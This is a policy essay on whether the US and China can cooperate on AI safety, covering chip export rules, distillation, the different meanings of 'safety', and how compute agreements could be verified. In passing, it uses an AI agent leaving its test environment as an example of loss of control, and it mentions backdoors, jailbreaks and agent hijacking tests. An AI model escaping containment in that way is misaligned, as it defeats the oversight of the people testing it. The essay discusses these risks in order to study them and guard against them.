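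Suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use the chips to give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies to linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading work across several buildings. The limit is the computing power of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence. Suppliers have to ask who owns a data centre's customers, and a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also requires licences for most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil,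 where it sees a high risk that someone will pass them on.

China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day and said the rule departed from what Xi and Trump had agreed, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry called it "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction".

Scholars at Fudan University explain why Beijing links chips to safety, calling chips the "most practically consequential and readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI talks. Chinese officials can't easily tell whether Americans mean what they say about shared risks, but they can see whether a shipment arrives. Beijing also has a tactical reason to link the two, since it wants chips and Washington wants safer Chinese models.

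American officials keep chip controls and AI safety separate because they see the controls as protecting their lead, which they don't want to trade for precautions they think China should take anyway. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser when the administration restricted chip exports to China, evidently sees no contradiction between competing with China and talking to it. *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026) argues that neither country should race ahead without discussing the gravest dangers with the other.

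In practice, the separation is hard to maintain, because Chinese officials can hardly regard the AI dialogue and the new chip rule as unrelated when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is in charge of both. Bessent leads the American side of the dialogue, and BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the rule. According to a Politico report cited in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, Bessent himself pushed it through.

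Yet Xi met Trump three days after the announcement, and China still promised more cooperation on AI. The controls therefore seem to block ambitious projects, such as a shared limit on compute, more than they block meetings or warnings about accidents.

Beijing has also turned down chips it could have had. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made some sales to China possible after case-by-case review. By May, Washington had reportedly allowed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* attributes this to the Communist Party's limits on purchases. The Fudan scholars blame the American conditions. The US government would take a share of the revenue, and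 the chips would pass through the United States for testing, which made China worry about tampering. Both explanations are plausible. China also has its own chip industry to protect, which supplied over 41 percent of the AI chips shipped in the country in 2025.

The new rule still allows safety work. By a rough calculation, 750 H100 chips would need about two years to perform the 2×10^25 operations used in the largest training runs for released Chinese models, but they could easily run a safety institute's tests. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so foreign institutes could ask it to exempt supervised safety testing above the limit.

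Washington could also withdraw the rule, as it has eased others. In November 2025, as part of the trade truce with China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) suspended for one year a rule that extended its controls to affiliates of restricted companies. A court might also strike the new rule down. WilmerHale notes that BIS had previously backed a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law.

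### Smuggling, copying and closed models

During the May summit, Anthropic warned that Chinese laboratories could come within a few months of American models by using gaps in the chip controls, computing power rented abroad and large-scale distillation. These practices differ in legal status. Smuggling a restricted chip is a crime in the United States, while renting one in Malaysia was allowed under BIS's advice until November. Distilling a company's model without permission usually breaks its terms of use, but it is less clear whether it breaks any law.

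Three major American developers have reported large-scale distillation of their models, according to CSIS. The developers know more than anyone else about what happens on their servers, but they also gain if Washington restricts their rivals. China's commerce ministry called American sanctions over "theft of trade secrets" malicious and credited Chinese companies' progress to basic research and sustained investment. The statement Xinhua published didn't address the evidence against any particular company.

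Accusations of distillation hinder safety work because testing a model looks a lot like copying it. Safety testers and people collecting data for distillation both send thousands of questions and save the answers. A company that guards against copying may therefore block a Chinese institute that only wants to test the model's safety.

In June 2026, foreigners lost access to Anthropic's strongest models. Chinese officials fear what such models could do to their country's infrastructure, but Chinese institutes can't measure the danger without access. To judge whether American models are safe, Chinese officials have to rely on the developer's word or on American and British tests. American testers, by contrast, can download most Chinese models and examine them directly.

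An institute that both countries trust could narrow this gap. A Chinese laboratory might write 200 questions about attacks on power grids, and the institute would put them to the American model and report only how often the model refused. The laboratory would learn about the safeguards but receive no answers to train on. American companies would have to agree to give the institute access, and they may see little benefit in helping a competitor's government.

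The October order against Chinese AI in federal agencies has less effect on safety work, because it concerns what officials use in their offices. But if it contains no exemption for testing, it could prevent CAISI from running the Chinese models it is supposed to evaluate.

### When "safety" means something else

The Chinese word for "safety" also covers political stability, so a Chinese safety test may check for forbidden opinions. China Media Project examined sample questions written with help from a body involved in drafting China's chatbot standard. Some tested whether a model would identify advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power, or academic research as a possible form of "terrorism and extremism". Ten of the 17 companies that signed the December 2024 safety commitments had contributed to the standard.

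The effect is visible in the models. When the researchers asked in English for Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and instead praised the government's protection of ethnic cultures. A foreign regulator that accepted a Chinese safety certificate without checking what the test covered might therefore also be approving censorship.

Officials can avoid this problem by naming a particular danger. Chinese concern about such dangers has become more explicit since that research appeared in July 2025. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The article didn't call for slowing down,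 and some readers may take it as the journal's own view.

Even this warning is hard to translate. *Qiushi* described an "intelligence explosion", which in English usually means AI rapidly improving itself, but some Chinese readers take the phrase more loosely to mean a "burst" of intelligence. Trump added to the confusion on 29 September 2026 by signing an order that renames artificial intelligence "super intelligence" throughout the US government and stops recognising the old term, as the state broadcaster CCTV reported.

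### A shared vocabulary for risk

Liu Chong wants the two countries to begin by agreeing on their terms. He directs a centre for science, technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security. The Korean news agency Newspim, citing the South China Morning Post, reported his proposal soon after the September summit. Liu wants governments, companies and researchers to use common definitions for three decisions:

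- how much independent behaviour by an AI system is dangerous
- which kinds of model behaviour count as a security incident
- when a growing risk should make a developer slow or stop training

Without an agreed definition of loss of control, Chinese companies and American officials may not know whether to use the incident channel. For example, if an agent leaves its test environment, reads a public website and returns without doing any damage, a company in Hangzhou might call this a software bug, while an American official calls it a loss of control.

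Liu doubts that anyone can draw fixed red lines while the technology changes so quickly, and prefers responses that adjust as the risk changes. Liu's view differs from that of the scientists who have spent years proposing red lines. A flexible system would be less likely to go out of date, but a company could more easily argue that its case wasn't serious. Experts could combine the two approaches by fixing a few thresholds and reviewing them every six months.

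Liu's proposal separates safety from the technology contest. He says that neither country needs to share core technology or model parameters, and that a minimum of cooperation should continue even if the competition gets worse. That is closer to Washington's position than to the commerce ministry's. But he thinks American companies should disclose more about risks because their best models are closed. The proposal is worth taking seriously because his institute has ties to state security, though it is not necessarily government policy.

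The negotiators could build on the 14 rounds of Track 2 talks on AI and security that Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution have held since October 2019. Each side has also published three reports on terminology, according to Tsinghua CISS. Officials could adopt the definitions that suit the incident channel and test them on past cases such as the attack on Hugging Face.

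Agreeing on wording won't give China and the United States the same institutions. China hasn't taken up Anthropic's idea of outside monitors inside AI companies, though its regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, as the technology analyst Poe Zhao points out in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. If only one country adopts such monitors, its experts will have detailed evidence about dangerous behaviour during training but no counterparts in the other country with whom to compare it.

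### Politics at home

American politicians face more criticism for being soft on China than for being hard on it. Before the November rule, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused the Commerce Department of doing too little to keep advanced chips from China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and a leading opponent of the controls, had also resigned before the rule over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. Chen Hong, a scholar in Shanghai, told Global Times that the rule resulted from domestic pressure and a struggle between departments. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, has reason to print that explanation, but WilmerHale also sees signs of a split within the American government.

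The Republicans' losses in the midterm elections probably won't change this. Cantwell, who made the complaint, is a Democrat, and a House committee had already advanced a bill to align allies' controls on chipmaking equipment with America's. Trump may instead seek agreements that please his own voters. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips and could help Trump in farming states.

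Less is known about the arguments in Beijing, because the party keeps them private. Its restrictions on buying American chips suggest that self-reliance has strong support, and an official who accepted Washington's conditions could look weak. Chinese companies also want some of the technology that *Qiushi* warned about. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs, so a proposal to slow that kind of research would meet opposition from industry as well as nationalists.

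These pressures make public concessions difficult for both governments, but technical work attracts less attention. Officials could truthfully present an incident channel as protection for their own hospitals and power stations, without praising the other country.

### Legal risks for researchers and companies

A scientist can usually present a published paper in Beijing without breaking American export rules. Helping a Chinese colleague with an unpublished method is riskier, particularly if the colleague works for a restricted organisation such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Because of that risk, a cautious university lawyer may advise against the trip.

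Foreign visitors also face legal uncertainty in China. China widened its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover data and documents related to national security, and a foreigner who asks how a Chinese model failed a security test can't be sure the question is legal. Chinese engineers could face a similar problem if China's proposed export controls apply to what they explain abroad.

The November rule could affect joint projects too. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers need a licence to provide remote access for training models for Chinese organisations. A Singaporean institute that trained a large model with a Beijing partner to study its safety might need American permission, even though no American took part.

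There is little public evidence of how many meetings or projects such fears have prevented. Some exchanges continue. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* describes its staff's visits to Shanghai and Beijing to look for common ground before the May summit. It argues that when Americans stay away, they don't reduce the risk, and others design the frameworks without them. Wong (2026) calls for much wider academic collaboration in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*

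Chinese experts have raised the same problem. In May, AI Safety in China summarised the views of one expert who warned against using AI security as an "all-purpose justification" for restricting scientific exchange and the movement of talent. She wanted the official talks to focus on high-risk subjects, such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

Both governments could publish a short list of subjects that researchers may discuss, such as how to report incidents or contain agents during a test. Researchers who kept to the list would have written assurance that they weren't breaking export or secrecy laws. The list wouldn't protect anyone from a political arrest or a hostile congressional hearing, but it would give lawyers a reason to approve cooperation.

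### Who should write the rules?

The United States opposes putting the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, as China wants. At a Security Council meeting in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, said the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", according to Concordia AI. Washington prefers to spread its own practices through companies and allies, and it hasn't joined WAICO.

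If a group of like-minded states wrote the rules, a country such as Indonesia might have no say in them. The expert quoted by AI Safety in China said that governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers. Another Chinese analysis, from CISS, argues that American talk of "existential risks" from frontier models makes American companies look like both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. The analysis treats China's own phrase, "AI safety is a global public good", as a challenge to Western dominance. Both countries' language therefore serves their interests, though the dangers may still be real.

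While this dispute lasts, a single worldwide body with power over frontier developers is very unlikely, but much useful work doesn't need one. The US and China can exchange warnings directly, and safety institutes can run the same test without belonging to the same organisation. If a Brazilian and a Chinese laboratory get the same result from a hijacking test, that result is useful even if Brazil's government doesn't trust WAICO.

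A larger problem would arise if each group developed its own tests and refused to recognise the others'. Companies would then repeat the testing or choose the easiest examiner. Governments could prevent this by agreeing on how to run and report tests, while letting their own laws determine who may punish a company.

### What policy can't remove

| Obstacle | What governments could change | What would probably remain |
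|---|---|---|
| Chips | The rule on rented chips, China's limits on purchases | America's wish to lead and China's wish not to depend on it |
| Copying and closed models | Barriers to supervised testing | Companies' fear of losing secrets |
| Different meanings of safety | Undefined terms for risks and incidents | The party's control of political speech |
| Legal risks for researchers | Unclear rules on permitted subjects | Suspicion of espionage |
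| Venues | Refusal to recognise each other's tests | Disagreement over who should set binding rules |

Hacking shows how much distrust remains. CSIS reports strong evidence that Chinese state-sponsored hackers have gained access to American energy, water and communications networks, and could use that access in a conflict. When reporters asked Trump whether he had raised cyberattacks with Xi in May, he said that Xi had talked about American attacks on China, and added, "what they do, we do too."

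If China or the United States keeps hackers in the other's power grid, it will struggle to convince the other that a runaway AI agent was an accident. Neither country is likely to withdraw its spies for the sake of AI safety, and neither could easily check whether the other had. They could still promise to keep AI agents away from hospitals and nuclear command systems, since an uncontrolled agent there would threaten both countries.

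CSIS describes another tension that dialogue cannot remove. Both governments want the most capable models for their strategic competition, but those models also create security threats that the governments may be unable to manage. Either government could easily accept a precaution that delays its models by a week, but a year's delay could decide which country leads.

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former White House official who favours maximum pressure, said the September summit's modest results might be close to the most the relationship allows. He is probably right for now about measures that would slow either country down. But Liu and Sullivan, who are on opposite sides of the contest, both think the two countries can manage some risks while they compete. For example, officials could agree on what counts as an AI incident without first settling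 who may buy which chips.

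## What could rivals work on together, and could they check each other's promises?

The United States and China could fairly safely work together on procedures for managing risk and on methods for checking each other's promises. Joint testing for dangerous capabilities would be riskier, and joint research on making models safer would be riskier still. Each government could probably check the other's promises about very large training runs if it had inspectors on site. Small runs are much harder to check, and developers need less compute each year to reach the same capability.

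### How joint safety work can backfire

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) sets out four risks for a government that works with a rival on AI safety:

- The work may make AI more capable everywhere. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, makes it safer but also more useful.
- The rival may gain more than its partner. Testers know ways to get better performance from a model, such as telling it to "think step by step", and a rival could use them to improve its own models.
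- The work may reveal secrets about something other than AI. Experts can't estimate what an AI attack would do to a power grid without discussing the grid's weak points.
- The rival may commit sabotage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in software that the two countries write together.

Bucknall and colleagues rated several areas of work against these risks:

| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Advantage to the rival | Exposed secrets | Sabotage |
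|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-management protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are the safest area for rivals to work on together. A protocol might set out what a company should do when a model fails a test, or what an incident report should contain. Agreeing on the contents of incident reports would also help the new incident channel between Washington and Beijing. Experts can write a protocol from what both sides already know. But it may change little. Some Chinese companies, for example, promised safety frameworks and never published them. Countries also sometimes use international standards to favour their own companies.

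Verification methods are a second area rivals could work on together. An inspector who counts chips in a data centre may also learn how its owner protects it, but the two sides can agree in advance to limit what the inspector learns. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let each other's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory, but the treaty limited how sharp the images could be, and the host could inspect the plane before it took off. A backdoor in a verification system could let a country fake compliance. Publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws would reduce that risk.

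Evaluations rank third, though much depends on what they test. Two institutes could compare how often models give false answers, and neither would have to reveal anything sensitive. But a good test of how much a model can help with biological weapons draws on knowledge that governments keep secret, and anyone who wants a model that can help with them could use the test to measure progress.

Research on making models safer is probably the least suitable area for rivals to work on together. Bucknall and colleagues didn't rate it, but their criteria count against it, since the work could strengthen a rival's models and reveal how each side trains its own. Some projects, such as work on containing an AI agent during a test, are much safer to share than others. Researchers already do a good deal of joint work openly. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors for American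 AI safety researchers.

The ranking measures only risk. Verification may be worth more than protocols despite ranking below them, because neither government is likely to accept a burdensome limit if it can't tell whether the other is keeping to it.

### How far American and Chinese documents agree

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They collected the documents in April 2024 and read them in the original languages. They sorted 430 passages by the risk or governance method each discussed, and two of the researchers independently judged how far the countries agreed on each subject. "Strong" overlap meant that most or all of the passages agreed. They left out international declarations, so most of the documents were not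 written to appeal to foreign readers.

| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users, unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety, consulting companies and experts |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity, bias, opaque models, failure in unusual conditions | Model evaluations, adversarial testing, outside audits, registration, watermarks |
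| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure of information, liability |

The United States and China agree most on the least controversial subjects. On dangerous capabilities, they often used similar words for different concerns. American documents covered whether a model would make it easier to build a chemical weapon. CAICT listed hazardous chemicals as a type of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. TC260 mentioned chemical and biological weapons in one draft of its chatbot standard but removed the mention from a later draft.

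The comparison can help diplomats decide where to start, but it is little evidence of what companies do. Documents from both countries called for adversarial testing, yet a common jailbreak worked easily on a DeepSeek model released a year later. The comparison is also weakened because Siddiqui and colleagues didn't measure how consistently they sorted the passages, and because the American side relied heavily on an executive order by President Biden that President Trump has since rescinded. TC260 has since begun to treat loss of control as a current problem, so Chinese documents may have moved closer to the American position of 2024 while the US was moving away from it.

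### How one country could check another

Suppose both governments promise to test every very large model for dangerous capabilities before release. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides checking such a promise into two problems. Inspectors have to confirm that what a company declares is true and that nobody is using a large number of chips without declaring it.

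A company would first declare its data centres, its chips and what it trained on them. To check a declared training run, inspectors could repeat a small part of it on a separate set of chips that both countries had secured, and see whether they got the same result. They would then compare the computing the company had declared with what its chips could have done in that time. A large difference would suggest that some chips had been used for something else. The company's code and data could stay on the secured machines, so that inspectors could learn whether the declaration was accurate without taking away any secrets.

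Power meters could help rivals check each other's promises by showing whether a data centre is training AI. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Answering users' questions doesn't produce this rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that an outside meter could recognise at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of readings, if the operator wasn't trying to hide them. The readings reveal almost nothing about the model.

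But Kimpson and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could trigger it. They also accepted false alarms in 1 percent of five-minute readings, or about three a day at a site that was keeping its promises. Inspectors would need to combine many readings before accusing anyone.

Chips could also record their own activity. This would give the most detailed evidence, but each country would have to trust the other's hardware. Chinese officials already worry that Washington might tamper with Nvidia chips on their way to China, and American officials would be unlikely to rely on records kept by a Huawei chip. Both countries could more easily accept separate devices that experts from each had examined, and engineers could attach some of these devices to existing chips.

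Employees may notice violations that technical monitoring doesn't detect. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, so governments could start them soon. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret project to a foreign inspector could be prosecuted for espionage, and an American who revealed a classified project would also be in serious trouble. An agreement would have to make such reports legal in both countries, and even then many employees would be afraid to speak. Intelligence agencies will keep watching in any case, but they seldom want to show a rival their evidence.

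Baker and colleagues think that governments could eventually combine six fairly independent ways to check each other's promises, so that the failure of one wouldn't ruin the system. Most of the technical ones still need years of development or testing against determined cheats.

### Tracking chips from the factory

Undeclared chips are easier to find if someone has counted all chips from the start. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that tracking chips from the factory would probably work better than searching for secret data centres. A few companies dominate the supply chain. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory those processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines.

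Inspectors could record each chip when it leaves the factory and check later that it is where its owner says it is. China would have to open its own factories to inspectors, because they supply a large share of the AI chips used there. Countries such as Malaysia would also have to take part, since Chinese developers rent many of their best chips abroad. The system would need much the same information about customers as the American rule of November 2026 on rented chips, a rule Beijing calls coercion.

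Chips already in use are harder to trace. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's figures for about 20 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI could name the owners of 15.7 million, but had located the data centres of only 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips might remain unaccounted for after a thorough search. They consider finding hidden data centres harder than monitoring known ones, but most of the eight proposals for international agreements they reviewed paid more attention to monitoring.

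### How large a training run would inspectors have to find?

Suppose the two governments agree to declare every training run of at least 10^26 operations, the size at which China's draft export controls would apply. The number of chips a run needs is

chips = total operations ÷ (operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds)

A chip that can do 10^15 operations a second completes about 3.1×10^21 operations in 90 days at 40 percent of its capacity. The developer would therefore need about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including a share of the power for cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 45 megawatts.

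A site that size is hard to miss. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, mainly because of their large cooling equipment. Their estimate comes from one program for reading satellite images, which found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. But a satellite image shows only that a data centre exists, so inspectors would still have to find out what it was training.

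The bigger problem is that developers keep finding more efficient methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. The table applies the same assumptions about chips and time to several cases.

| Training run | Chips | Power |
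|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| Same capability a year later | 10,700 | 15 MW |
| Same capability two years later | 3,600 | 5 MW |
| Largest runs behind released Chinese models (2×10^25) | 6,400 | 9 MW |
| 10^24 operations | 320 | 0.45 MW |

At that rate, after about 16 months a developer could match the original model at a site too small for satellites to find reliably. The governments could keep the limit at 10^26 operations, which would remain fairly easy to check but permit more capable models every year. Or they could lower it, but inspectors would then have to find ever smaller sites. Chinese developers' training runs already need sites close to the smallest that satellites can find, though the developers often use data centres much larger than a single run requires.

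### What counting chips can't show

Open weights weaken this kind of checking because the developer has already done most of the computing. Adapting a downloaded model takes only a handful of chips, too few for an inspector to notice. A limit on training could still prevent developers from building the next dangerous model.

Distillation has a similar effect. It lets a company reach a given capability with less compute than the usual estimates suggest, so a training run below the limit may produce a model that the governments meant to cover. The governments could add a test of what a model can do, but the test would come only after the developer has built the model.

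Developers can also divide training among several sites. Each site then looks less important than the whole project, and inspectors who examine them one at a time may not realise they are linked. An agreement therefore has to count linked sites as one and require companies to declare the links. Chip records are more useful here than satellite images because they show how many chips a company controls in total.

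For these reasons, governments can't rely on compute limits alone to keep dangerous abilities from criminals. They are better suited to slowing the few companies that build the most capable models, because building those models still takes enormous numbers of chips.

### MIRI's proposed ban on superintelligence

The most demanding design comes from Scher and colleagues at MIRI. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task, until researchers know how to do it safely. They think learning how could take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement through a joint council and press other countries to join.

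Under their plan, nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 operations. That is a twentieth of the compute in the largest known Chinese runs, and less than DeepSeek used for R1. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The rule is so strict because, as calculated above, a run of 10^24 operations needs only about 320 chips for 90 days.

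The agreement would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence or make the limits impossible to check. Scher and colleagues don't like banning research, but they argue that better methods would otherwise soon make any limit on chips ineffective. One invention, the transformer design behind today's chatbots, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. To enforce the ban, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. They could impose sanctions on a country that refused to comply and, as a last resort, disrupt its work.

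Whether such a plan is justified depends mainly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify it. Someone who thinks the chance is far smaller, or expects safety research to keep up, will think the plan bans better medical and scientific AI for little gain. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can predict at what point a model becomes dangerous, so it is wiser to stop too early than too late.

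The research ban looks like the weakest part. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work, which makes it feasible to interview them. But research leaves far less evidence than a data centre does, and a government that wanted to cheat could assign the work to its most loyal scientists.

Critics also fear that tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues accept the risk but think the present course is worse, because a handful of people might end up controlling a superintelligence. Their argument is persuasive only if superintelligence is realistic. But the monitoring would be dangerous from the start, particularly in China, where the security services could use a list of leading AI researchers for other purposes.

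Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government is ready to sign. Washington would give up its chance to extend its lead. Beijing might object too, because existing American models would remain the best. And since both countries would keep their chips, either could leave the agreement and start a large training run fairly quickly. The plan is therefore more useful now as a description of what a complete ban would require than as a proposal for the next summit. Scher and colleagues suggest reaching it in stages, beginning with greater openness and measures to build trust.

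*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a less drastic system. Countries would regulate their own developers, and an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would check that they did it properly. Only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips. This would offer China something it wants in return for inspections, but the United States has so far refused to trade chips for safety promises. Belfield also imagines the United States and its allies building frontier models together and making agreements with adversaries only at the end. Beijing would probably see this as another attempt to keep China behind.

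### Starting with tests that both countries accept

Mutual recognition of tests would require much less trust. Each country would accept results from the other's approved laboratories instead of repeating the tests. It wouldn't have to accept the other country's laws or agree that a model that passes is safe enough to sell.

Chinese and American institutes could begin by testing how easily attackers can hijack an AI agent. Companies in both countries want agents that customers can trust, and these tests would reveal less sensitive information than tests on biological weapons. The institutes would agree on the attacks, the number of attempts and what counts as a failure, then separately test the same downloaded model. If one found that 5 percent of attacks succeeded and the other found 20 percent, they would look for the reason and correct the method. Once their results regularly matched,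 a regulator in another country, such as Brazil, could accept a report from either institute.

Open weights help because each institute can examine an identical copy and repeat the other's work. With a closed model, a tester can't easily prove that the version it examined is the one customers use.

Rivals could build on a joint testing trial that an international network of AI safety institutes has carried out with software from Britain and Singapore. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that American and Chinese experts discuss technical standards for reliability and adversarial testing, and keep national security out of those meetings. The gravest dangers would then be left to the government talks. Officials there could start by agreeing on which dangers to test for, without exchanging the test questions.

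The two governments could also ask developers to announce very large training runs beforehand, or invite each other's experts to test a power meter at one ordinary data centre. A false announcement would be hard to detect at first, so neither country should relax its defences because of what the other announces. But during the meter test, engineers would learn which instruments work in a real building, and officials would learn how much access the other side will allow, before either country relied on such checks for its security.
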